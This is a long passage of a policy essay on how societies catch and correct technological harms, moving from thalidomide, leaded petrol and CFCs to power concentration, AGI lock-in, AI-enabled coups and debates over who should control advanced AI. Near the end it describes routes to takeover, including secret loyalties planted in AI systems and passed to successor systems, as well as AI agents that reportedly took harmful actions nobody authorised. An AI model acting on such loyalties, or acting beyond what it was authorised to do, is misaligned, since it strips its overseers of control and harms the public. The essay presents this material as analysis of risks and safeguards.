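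In late 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, independently linked limb defects in newborns to thalidomide. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in West Germany about two weeks after Lenz warned the firm. These defects are normally so rare that a single doctor could notice an increase. A drug that slightly raised the rate of a common illness might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Even after Lenz's warning, thalidomide remained on sale in Canada until March 1962 and in Japan until September.

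Few American babies were affected by thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve it. When she first refused, she found the evidence of its safety inadequate but did not foresee birth defects. She then read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor in Scotland whose patients had developed nerve damage, and asked the company seeking approval to show that the drug would not harm a fetus. The doctor's report helped protect American families because one agency had the power to keep the drug off the market.

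Congress strengthened that power in 1962 by requiring firms to prove that new drugs worked and to obtain the agency's explicit approval. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the law had done patients more harm than good. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and he found little sign that the new rules had kept mainly ineffective drugs off the market. He estimated that patients' net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their spending on drugs. His estimate depends on how many new drugs firms would have introduced without the law, which is uncertain because the number had already begun to fall before 1962.

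Wildavsky drew a similar contrast between prevention and innovation. marhar (2007) quotes a passage in which his example of anticipation is a ban on certain drugs, and his example of resilience is an industry that creates new drugs for new diseases.

A harmful refusal to approve a drug is also harder to notice than a harmful drug. Lenz could examine babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, but no doctor can identify the patients whom an undeveloped medicine would have saved. When a drug is only delayed, comparing countries can reveal the loss. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many useful drugs had reached British patients years before American ones. He could make that comparison only because the two countries had separate regulators, and under a single worldwide regulator the effects of caution would have been harder to detect.

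### Leaded petrol

Petrol containing tetraethyl lead, which stopped engines from knocking, went on sale in the United States in 1923. The following year, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. Some cities and states banned the fuel, and its makers suspended sales while the government investigated. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before anyone recognised the danger. The harm was therefore partly foreseen. But a government committee examined garage workers and drivers for a few months, found no good reason for a ban, and recommended further research.

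At the time, scientists paid by the industry, above all Robert Kehoe, did most of that research. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field. Kehoe's findings became the basis for a mistaken limit on safe exposure. Millions of people used leaded petrol, but very few researchers studied its effects, and they had little reason to question one another's assumptions.

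The challenge came from an outsider, Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had used lead to measure the age of the Earth and kept finding lead contamination in his samples. In 1965 he argued that industry had raised people's exposure far above its natural level. The poisoning had been hard to see because there were few unexposed people to compare everyone else with.

The United States began to limit lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet other pollution rules. Average lead levels in Americans' blood then fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, which was strong evidence that petrol had been a major source. A driver who chose unleaded petrol could do almost nothing about the lead from other people's cars, so ending the exposure required a rule that applied to everyone. Bocconi University's essay argues that polluters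 generally lack an incentive to fix such harms themselves, so regulators or courts have to compel them. Governments acted one country at a time, and Algeria became the last to end sales of leaded petrol for cars in 2021.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

The firms that made CFCs did not need anyone's permission. Local knowledge could not have revealed the danger, because nobody using a spray can or a refrigerator could see what was happening to the ozone layer. Detecting the damage took scientific knowledge, which Hayek had conceded that experts might be best placed to hold.

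But those experts did not follow a single plan. In the early 1970s James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, detected CFCs in the air with a device he had invented. His results led Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, at the University of California, to investigate what happened to the gases, and they published their warning in 1974. In 1985 a British team using ground-based instruments reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but NASA's software had flagged them as possible errors. The independent British measurements helped show that the satellite's readings were real.

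The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but other uses and other countries' emissions continued to damage the ozone layer. In 1987 two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which initially required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Members later agreed to end nearly all production, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. Restrictions on trade with non-members gave countries a reason to join, and every country eventually did. A fund helped poorer members switch to other chemicals.

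If the treaty's members cannot all agree to tighten the limits on a listed chemical, a two-thirds majority can tighten them for everyone. This departs from Collingridge's advice to give every group a veto.

Ozone depletion was easier to correct because few companies made CFCs, substitutes were available or could be developed, and the ozone layer can recover, though scientists do not expect it to recover fully over Antarctica until about 2066. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

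### Observers and common rules

In all four cases, people outside the controlling firm or government noticed at least part of the harm before those in control ended it. This supports letting many people observe, compare and complain, but not necessarily letting many people release a technology with no one able to stop them. Kelsey's refusal relied on both scattered observers and a central authority that could block the drug. Leaded petrol and CFCs harmed people who had not chosen to use them, and ending that harm took common rules, which national governments and a treaty set without a single world authority.

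Four cases chosen because they are well known cannot show how often this happens. They also leave out harms that nobody has yet traced to their cause, so they probably make correction look more reliable than it is. Humanity survived all of these losses.

Someone also has to monitor compliance with common rules after they come into force. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal production, and within about two years emissions had fallen sharply. The scientists could not enforce the ban themselves, but they could show governments that someone was breaking a rule all those governments had accepted.

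## Motives, accountability and power that cannot be taken back

Evidence that a technology does harm is useful only if somebody in control wants to end the harm or is forced to. A government may know which factory is poisoning a river and still let it operate, because it needs the owner's support but not that of the people downstream. Most of the models so far assumed that decision-makers wanted the best for everyone and could fail only by being mistaken. If they may also be selfish, it matters whose losses they have reason to take into account.

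### Why a sole controller might take more care

Suppose ten rulers each govern one province. Each can release a technology that earns its ruler's province 10 but does 20 of harm, spread equally across all ten. Each ruler compares a gain of 10 with a local harm of 2 and goes ahead. When all ten have done so, every province has gained 10 and lost 20. A single ruler of all ten would compare the gain of 10 with the total harm of 20 and refuse every release.

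A sole ruler also has more reason to look for harms that nobody has noticed. If a study costing 3 would prevent a loss of 20, a ruler who bears the whole loss will pay for the study. If ten rulers split the loss equally, each would save only 2, so none would pay for the study alone.

The economist Mancur Olson applied similar reasoning to government in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything and moves on. A bandit who settles down and taxes the same people every year does better if they prosper, so he has reason to protect them and even pay for public works.

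But such a ruler cares about other people's losses only as far as they reduce the ruler's own income. If taxes take 30 per cent of earnings, a technology that cuts earnings by 100 costs the ruler 30. An illness that affects people too old to work may cost the ruler nothing.

Rulers who are secure in power have more reason to think about the distant future. If a harm will appear in 30 years, a ruler with a 20 per cent chance of losing power each year has about a 0.1 per cent chance of still being in power then, while one with a 5 per cent yearly chance has a 21 per cent chance. But if secure rulers ignore the distant future, other people can do less about it.

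### The people a ruler needs

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, argues that a ruler's conduct depends largely on the size of the winning coalition, the group whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. A ruler who needs only a few generals can pay each of them handsomely, but millions of voters are too many to pay that way, so a ruler who needs their support does better by providing things that everyone can use, such as clean water.

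In a simple version, a society has 1,000 people. A technology would give the ruler a benefit of 100 to share among supporters, but would do total harm of 1,000, or 1 to each person. The last column shows the chance that a different, hidden harm striking ten people at random would affect at least one supporter.

| Supporters the ruler needs | Gain to each supporter | Harm to each supporter | Chance that the hidden harm strikes a supporter |
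|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 40% |
| 500 | 0.2 | 1 | 99.9% |

A ruler with 10 or 50 supporters releases the technology, although society as a whole loses 900. If there are more than 100 supporters, they would lose from the release themselves. The last column matters more for effects that nobody foresaw. A ruler who needs 500 people will almost certainly hear about the hidden harm from someone too useful to ignore, whereas a ruler who needs ten probably will not.

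Supporters also stay loyal for longer when the coalition is small and many people could replace them. If rulers need only 10 of the 1,000 possible supporters, someone who deserts has roughly a 1 per cent chance of a place in a rival's coalition. If rulers need 500, the chance is about a half, so supporters can demand more.

The statistical evidence for this argument is weaker than its logic. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed the book's data in 2008 and found that much of the apparent effect of coalition size disappeared when they controlled for democracy in the usual way. Even a large coalition does not protect everyone, because a majority can approve a technology that harms the minority, foreigners or people not yet born.

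### Who chooses what a technology is for

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that people can develop most technologies in several directions, and that those with power choose which. They choose partly out of self-interest and partly from a vision of progress that they persuade others to share. In medieval Europe, for instance, better farming methods and mills raised output, but lords and the Church took much of the gain. In the early decades of Britain's industrial revolution, factory owners grew rich while workers' wages rose little and their hours became longer. The benefits spread more widely later, as new industries needed more workers and workers gained the right to organise and vote.

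A vision can mislead even someone who sincerely believes in it. Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had led the building of the Suez Canal, insisted in the 1880s that a canal through Panama should also run at sea level, although the terrain and diseases there were very different. Some engineers wanted locks, but his success at Suez had given him the prestige to override them. About 20,000 people died, and the company collapsed.

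Even a body that can only block a technology needs oversight, because that power can also serve private interests. In 1191 Abbot Samson of Bury St Edmunds ordered the demolition of a local dean's new windmill because it would take business from the abbey's mills.

Acemoglu and Johnson want stronger "countervailing powers", such as trade unions, voters and a free press, to restrain the people directing a technology. None of these powers would be able to release the technology alone. However, economic historians still dispute when British wages began to rise, and it is easier to say afterwards which direction would have helped workers than to choose it at the time. Countervailing powers would not have helped the leader of 1912 foresee the algae, but a fishermen's union might have forced a response once the fish began to die.

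### Whether dependence keeps people decent

So far the ruler's character has stayed fixed while the incentives changed. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written about the dangers of centralising advanced AI, thinks that power also changes what people want. His explanation runs as follows:

1. Most people want some good things for others, along with other things that are less admirable.
2. The people around them reward decent behaviour and punish the rest.
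3. Motives are hard to hide, so it is often easier to become more decent than to pretend.
4. Someone with enough power no longer needs those rewards or fears those punishments, and others stop delivering bad news.
5. The less admirable desires then have more room to grow.

The process of gaining power may make this worse, because people willing to act badly have an advantage in getting it and may then excuse what they did. Cotton-Barratt thinks the same argument applies to organisations. A few rival holders of power could restore some of the pressure to behave well by punishing one another's misconduct, unless they colluded. He adds that living at somebody's mercy is bad even if that person is kind, as it is for a slave with a benevolent master.

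He deliberately made a one-sided case, and he accepts that decentralised development could make it harder to keep safety standards high. On the opposite view of what security does to people, someone with no rivals to fear has less reason to be cruel and could pay advisers to be honest. But a comfortable ruler may have little reason to listen to them, since moral progress often begins with something unpleasant.

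### What happens in the laboratory

It is hard to tell from history whether power corrupts people or corrupt people seek power. Experiments can separate the two explanations by assigning power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and made 162 of them leaders. Each leader chose how to divide real money with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A leader could give up 10 points so that the followers gained 20, or take 50 more, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders could also take 150 more, which cost the followers 180.

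Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later ran almost the same experiment and analysed the choices of 149 leaders (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019). The table shows how many leaders took extra money at their followers' expense. The first column gives estimates from a statistical model and the second gives the raw shares.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
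| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In the first experiment, both extra followers and extra options made leaders more selfish. In the second, only extra options did. That result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added back 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. The researchers suggest that leaders may behave better when they can tell who their followers are, which would fit Cotton-Barratt's account, but 14 people are too few to show this.

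The extra option also tripled the maximum a leader could gain, so temptation may explain part of the effect. The distinction between power and temptation hardly matters for a transformative technology, since sole control would bring both more power and more to gain from misusing it.

A second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues tested whether people would break their own rules. Only about 3 per cent of participants said beforehand that a responsible leader should take the extra money. The researchers then had 168 leaders make decisions over 15 rounds, and gave 72 of them more power in two steps. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking the money, 47 per cent of those with little power never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power. People who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.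 The effect was strongest in leaders with high testosterone, but this finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

In *Abuse of power* (Hoeft and Mill, 2024), the powerful person enforced a rule instead of dividing a sum. Groups of four played 30 rounds, and each member could put up to 20 tokens into a common pot in every round. Each token returned half a token to each of the four members, so contributions benefited the group, but individuals did better by keeping their own tokens. One member, chosen at random for the whole game, could punish the others, who could not punish back. Hoeft and Mill counted it as abuse when this member punished someone who had contributed more than the punisher had.

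Over 80 per cent of punishers abused their power at least once. That figure alone could reflect occasional lapses, since someone with a 5 per cent chance of abuse in each round would have a nearly 80 per cent chance of at least one in 30 rounds. But punishers who could take away everything the others had earned abused their power more over time than those with weaker punishments. Making everyone's contributions visible reduced abuse among these very powerful punishers, even though nobody could act on what they saw, but made little difference among the weaker ones.

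Other experiments give less support to the idea that power corrupts. *When those who know do share* (Scholl, Landkammer and Sassenberg, 2019) tested whether powerful people selfishly keep important information from their group, as a controller might conceal a side effect. Three small experiments largely supported this prediction, but two larger, preregistered ones did not. Across all five, with 1,305 participants, the evidence for it was weak or absent. Giving people a shared goal did more to encourage them to share information, whether or not they had power.

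Many older studies only asked people to remember a time when they had power. In *Ease of retrieval moderates the effects of power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers doubt that such effects can be replicated, and find that the effects shrink or even reverse when the memory is hard to recall. Bendahan and colleagues also cite field studies from 2012 in which people of higher status behaved less ethically. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* reports two large replications of those studies that found no such pattern.

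The experiments are fairly good evidence that some people will take more for themselves when they can do so safely, but weaker evidence that power changes anyone's character. The first finding is enough to show that unaccountable control is risky. Students dividing a few dozen francs also differ greatly from the people who would control a transformative technology, who would have sought the position and might hold it for decades.

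### When nobody can replace the controller

Selfish or mistaken rulers have always lost power eventually. They die, their soldiers desert, their officials reinterpret orders, or foreign rivals defeat them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could remove all these causes of change:

1. An AI system need not age, and its owner could store exact copies of its goals in many places and correct any errors that crept in.
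2. AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, so a ruler would no longer depend on people who might refuse.
3. If a dispute arose about what the original rules meant, a stored copy of the original system could settle it.
4. A group that controlled most of the world's economic and military power would have no outside rival able to overthrow it.

They conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps far longer, but they do not claim that it will.

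Lock-in is easier to compare with ordinary politics if we treat it as a very low yearly chance that a regime is replaced. With a 1 per cent chance each year, a regime lasts 100 years on average and has almost no chance of lasting 1,000. With a one-in-a-million chance, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. The total harm from a ruler's mistaken values also grows as correction becomes less likely. If a ruler's indifference to a problem causes 5 units of harm a year and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone corrects it, the average total is 50 units. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, the average total is 5,000.

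A well-meaning ruler can also cause harm by making a goal permanent. A ruler in 1912 who sincerely wanted to feed people might have fixed "more food" as the permanent aim of government. Fishermen could then prove that fertiliser was killing the fish, and the policy would still not change. A ruler could avoid this by locking in a procedure for changing course, such as regular elections, but would then have to give up power after losing one.

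Even sympathetic writers consider the argument uncertain. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his own case for the importance of this century, and describes his main discussion of it as hand-wavy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that AI systems would reliably keep the goals their owners gave them, which nobody has yet shown how to ensure. They also assume that there is already a dominant power or an agreement among the powers. Their forecast covers a period vastly longer than any institution has lasted. But even a century of lock-in would be an irrecoverable loss for the people living under it.

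Spreading control among many holders would remove the fourth step but not necessarily the second. A government that taxed the profits of machines instead of wages would need its citizens less and so have less reason to represent them. In Bueno de Mesquita's terms, its winning coalition could shrink without a coup. Even if nobody ruled the world, citizens everywhere could lose the means of correcting their rulers if this happened in every country at once.

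### The atomic bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. No other case comes as close to sole control of a decisive technology. The economist Kaushik Basu points out in Mint (2026) that the bomb has been used in war only during this monopoly. He argues that restraint began once other countries had the bomb too, and that the same may be true of artificial intelligence.

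The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki when no other country had atomic weapons, but that monopoly may not explain the attacks. The United States had been fighting Japan for almost four years and had already burned dozens of Japanese cities with ordinary bombs. It then kept its monopoly for four more years without another atomic attack, even during the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and 1949. This is some evidence of restraint without a nuclear rival, although the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and would have struggled to win a war with them.

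The Americans also offered to give up their atomic monopoly under a plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous stages of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect every country. No government could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and rejected both the inspections and the loss of its veto.

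Each side was asking the other to take the first irreversible step. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own project while the United States kept the bomb until the last stage. The United States, once it had disarmed, could not have been sure of detecting a secret Soviet programme. A sole holder may sincerely intend to share control and still be unable to convince anyone, because the power that makes the offer valuable would also let the holder go back on it.

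Political scientists disagree about whether the world is safer when more countries have nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz claimed in 1981 that their gradual spread might be a good thing, because even leaders who were neither wise nor kind would be afraid to attack a country that could destroy several of their cities in return. Scott Sagan replied in their published debate, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), that the organisations controlling these weapons have accidents, follow faulty routines and pursue their own interests. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a guard at an airfield in Minnesota saw an intruder, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised the alarm. At another base, a wiring fault set off the wrong signal, and pilots ran to aircraft carrying nuclear weapons.

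India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir the following year. In Waltz's view, fear of the bomb kept the war small, while in Sagan's, Pakistan's army may have dared to start it because it believed the bomb would protect it.

The history of nuclear weapons alone cannot settle the matter. Nobody knows what Stalin would have done with a monopoly, or what the Americans would have done if theirs had lasted until they had thousands of bombs. The long peace between nuclear powers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even with a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war every year since 1949, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one.

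The bomb also differs from most transformative technologies in that it has little everyday use and its main harm is the one its makers intended. Its unintended effects surprised both monopolists and rivals. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists did not publish the first detailed warning that smoke from burning cities could cool the whole planet until 1983, when the United States and the Soviet Union already had tens of thousands of warheads between them.

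## The dispute over who should control advanced AI

Artificial intelligence is useful to almost anyone, unlike an atomic bomb, which is useful mainly to governments. A few American and Chinese companies build the most capable systems. Some people want a single government-backed project to take over that work, others want many independent developers, and the leading companies have begun to ask for limits on how fast they can develop these systems.

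### One Western project or several

Centralising Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would mean merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by researchers at Forethought, compares centralisation with keeping several projects, considering racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single project would end the race between Western companies. Forethought thinks the gain might be small, because governments could also restrain several companies through regulation, and competition sometimes encourages companies to be careful. Rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, and to publish safety research to appear responsible. Customers may also prefer safer products, if they can tell which are safer.

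Merging the American projects could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Pooling their computing power might lengthen it, and a longer lead would allow the United States to slow down when the technology became most dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response. Suppose the United States is 12 months from AGI and China is 18. If merging cuts the American time to 9 months, the lead grows from 6 months to 9. If China then cuts its own time to 13 months, the lead shrinks to 4. A single project might also be bureaucratic, and politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

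Security matters because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has the model. Suppose each of three projects has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen. The chance that at least one of them does is 27 per cent, so a single project would be safer even if its chance were 20 per cent. But a single project would also be a more valuable target, and thieves might try harder and start earlier. Forethought expects centralising to do more to keep weights from weaker groups than from China, which has the means to steal them and would then have an even stronger motive.

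Forethought is most worried about the concentration of power. A single project would have no Western rival with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so everyone else might have to make do with much weaker AI. It would also probably work more closely with the American government than any one of several projects could. The project's designers could add checks, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, but its leaders could later abandon them. A company with competitors, by contrast, has to offer good products to survive.

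Forethought guesses that centralising AI development would do more harm than good, but concludes that nobody should be confident either way. The guess could be wrong if, for example, governments cannot regulate a race or secure several projects at once. Forethought also thinks the number of projects matters less than how well people design and govern them.

One of Forethought's own suggestions is to let several companies build AI but require a central body's approval before they train much more capable systems. That body could block a reckless project without having a superior AI of its own to use against anyone.

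### If people lose control of the AI

A dictator can misuse AI only if it obeys people, and critics object that Forethought's verdict depends on the assumption that it will. Forethought put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended) below 10 per cent, and acknowledged that it had not modelled how to weigh this danger against the concentration of power.

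A rough calculation shows how much depends on that estimate. Suppose a single project, by being more careful, would reduce the chance of an AI takeover by three-tenths, but would raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3 to 7 per cent if people stayed in control. The table gives the total chance of either disaster.

| Chance of an AI takeover with several projects | Total danger with several projects | Total danger with one project |
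|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| 40% | 41.8% | 33.0% |

On these invented figures, the two arrangements are equally dangerous when the chance of a takeover is about 12.5 per cent. A single project is safer if the chance is higher, and several are safer if it is lower. But this assumes that a single project would be more careful. Forethought doubts that centralising would significantly reduce the risk of a takeover. If it made no difference to that risk, several projects would be safer on these figures however likely a takeover was.

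Another argument for fewer projects is that each one, like another draw from Bostrom's urn, carries its own chance of producing a badly built system that causes a worldwide disaster.

### Coups that need few people

Replacing soldiers and officials with AI could help someone seize power as well as keep it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which a few people could take over a country:

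- A head of state could insist that the AI systems doing this work obey nobody else.
- Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems could then pass on to the successors they help to build, including military ones.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that far surpasses everyone else's at planning, designing weapons or breaking into computers.

Having several developers helps most against the risk that one group has sole access to advanced AI, since a rival with similar AI could resist that group. It also provides more outside experts who might detect an AI system's secret loyalty to a person or group. It helps much less against a head of state, who could order obedient systems from any of the companies.

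Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, having independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and making sure no single official can command all of a government's AI. Most of these measures let more people stop misuse without letting more people release a dangerous system. Nobody has yet used AI to stage a coup, so there is no record from which to estimate how likely one is or how well the safeguards would work.

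### A temporary coalition

The first successful AGI project might become, in effect, the government of the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If developers can make AGI reliably follow instructions, the project's governing board will probably have the final say over what it does.
2. AGI might then improve itself so quickly that the project's abilities soon far exceeded everyone else's.
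3. The project could use those abilities to disarm other powers and keep them from building similar AI.
4. Whether to give any of this power back would be the project's own choice.

A private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its government could take it over first. But the government might then be running a project it had taken over in haste.

If this outcome is a serious possibility, Forethought argues, it becomes more desirable for a coalition of democratic governments to run the project. A company's board is not designed to govern a society. In a coalition, if one member government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because if votes depended on population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and assurances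 about their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to steal the technology or attack.

Forethought would not include every country in the coalition, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join.

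The arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to renegotiate it after a set number of years. Forethought's precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which governments set up under interim agreements in 1964 and made permanent in 1973. The time limit is needed because nobody knows how to design a good world government for a society with AGI, and people may understand the problem better later.

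A time limit works only if somebody can enforce it. Satellites did not let any member of Intelsat rule the others, but the coalition's project could become powerful enough to ignore its expiry date. To prevent that, member governments would have to keep control of something the project could not run without, such as its supply of chips. Forethought presents the coalition as a response to one possible danger, but does not recommend it all things considered.

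### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make it safer for many people to have powerful technology. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for speeding up inventions that make defence easier than attack, especially those that do not put anyone in charge. Examples include air filters that reduce the spread of disease and software that is harder to hack.

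Such defences could keep harm from spreading. Suppose each of ten developers has a 5 per cent chance of releasing a system that causes a worldwide disaster. The chance that at least one does is 40 per cent. If defences stopped nine in ten of these disasters, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent, the same as for a single developer without defences. Some defences also work against dangers that nobody has identified. An air filter, for example, can remove a virus that is new to science. But it is hard to think of a similar filter for an AI system that wins the trust of its human supervisors.

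In addition to defensive measures, Buterin suggested in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) that the world might need a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if legal liability proved too weak. In one version, the large chips used for AI would run only if three international bodies signed an approval every week. The same approval would work for every chip, so the signatories could not shut down a rival while letting a favoured company continue.

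This is an unusually pure example of a power to stop, but it also has the usual weakness of vetoes. If each body wrongly withheld 1 per cent of its signatures, independently of the others, there would be a 79 per cent chance of at least one needless shutdown each year. (Buterin made his fortune from a decentralised technology, which may make him readier to trust such systems.)

### Open weights and restricted release

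A company that keeps a model's weights secret can decide who uses it, while publishing the weights lets anyone download the model, modify it and run it on their own computers. In July 2026, 25 companies signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the American government not to restrict open-weight models. A week earlier, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it claimed rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Four days before the letter, there were reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*).

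The signatories argue that open weights spread the gains from AI, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and help defenders keep up with attackers who use AI. They also think that relying on a few closed models is dangerous in itself, because outsiders cannot detect their failures. This is close to the argument that many observers are more likely than a few to notice an unforeseen harm. But the signatories admit that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. A researcher who finds a serious fault in an open model can warn its users, but cannot make them all replace their copies.

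Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both could profit if more organisations ran their own models. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that the three most prominent companies that had not signed at first, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sold closed models and stood to gain most from restrictions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed within days, while Anthropic did not. A company's products are therefore an imperfect guide to its position. National rivalry doesn't predict positions well either, because Xi Jinping was making a similar case for openness at the time, according to a second article in Fortune (2026).

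By contrast, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it let only selected organisations use the model, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. The table compares the two releases.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided on the release | Anthropic | Moonshot AI |
| Who can use the model | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Anyone with enough computing power |
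| Who can modify it | Anthropic | Anyone who downloads the weights |
| Who can stop its use | Anthropic, or a government that can compel it | Each government within its own borders, and only in part |
| What the developer can take back | Access to the model | Access through its own service, but not copies of the weights |
| Who can examine it for faults | Anthropic and the people it admits | Any researcher with the necessary equipment |

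In each case, a single company made the first decision. Anthropic kept the power to reverse its decision, but it also kept the power to choose which organisations would be protected first. Moonshot gave up most of its control over the model, and even a majority of users, companies or governments cannot fully restore that control later.

Restricting a model helps only until somebody else releases one with similar abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The gap varies with the test and the date. In September 2026 the open model Kimi K3 scored 44 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the leading closed model scored 58. A few months may be enough to repair known flaws in important software, but not nearly enough to learn how a technology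 will change a society.

### Calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the proposal was sincere and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed.

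In September 2026, Amodei made a more definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that shares its slogan with an open letter. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and could soon advance beyond people's ability to understand and control it. He also cited incidents from that summer in which AI agents at several companies took harmful actions that nobody had authorised and their developers had not foreseen.

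Amodei's case depends on what people could learn during a delay. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal the relevant dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models reveal much more, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. This option-value argument is reasonable for faults that researchers can find in a model, but less convincing for effects that appear only after millions of people have changed how they work or learn.

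Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Evaluators could report a broken promise but not prevent one, so any power to enforce promises would have to come from the later agreements. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

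Anthropic had an obvious interest in how a slowdown worked. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic could keep its lead. This conflict of interest is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the pace, even if Amodei's warning is true.

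Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supported the proposal and promised to admit evaluators too. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he described two dangers: people might lose control to AI, or AI might give one person, company or country enormous power. He wants a "narrow middle path" between them. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Shares 2 Ways AI Progress Could Go Very Badly*, he stressed that pacing did not mean stopping, and thought companies could begin without new laws or an exemption from competition law.

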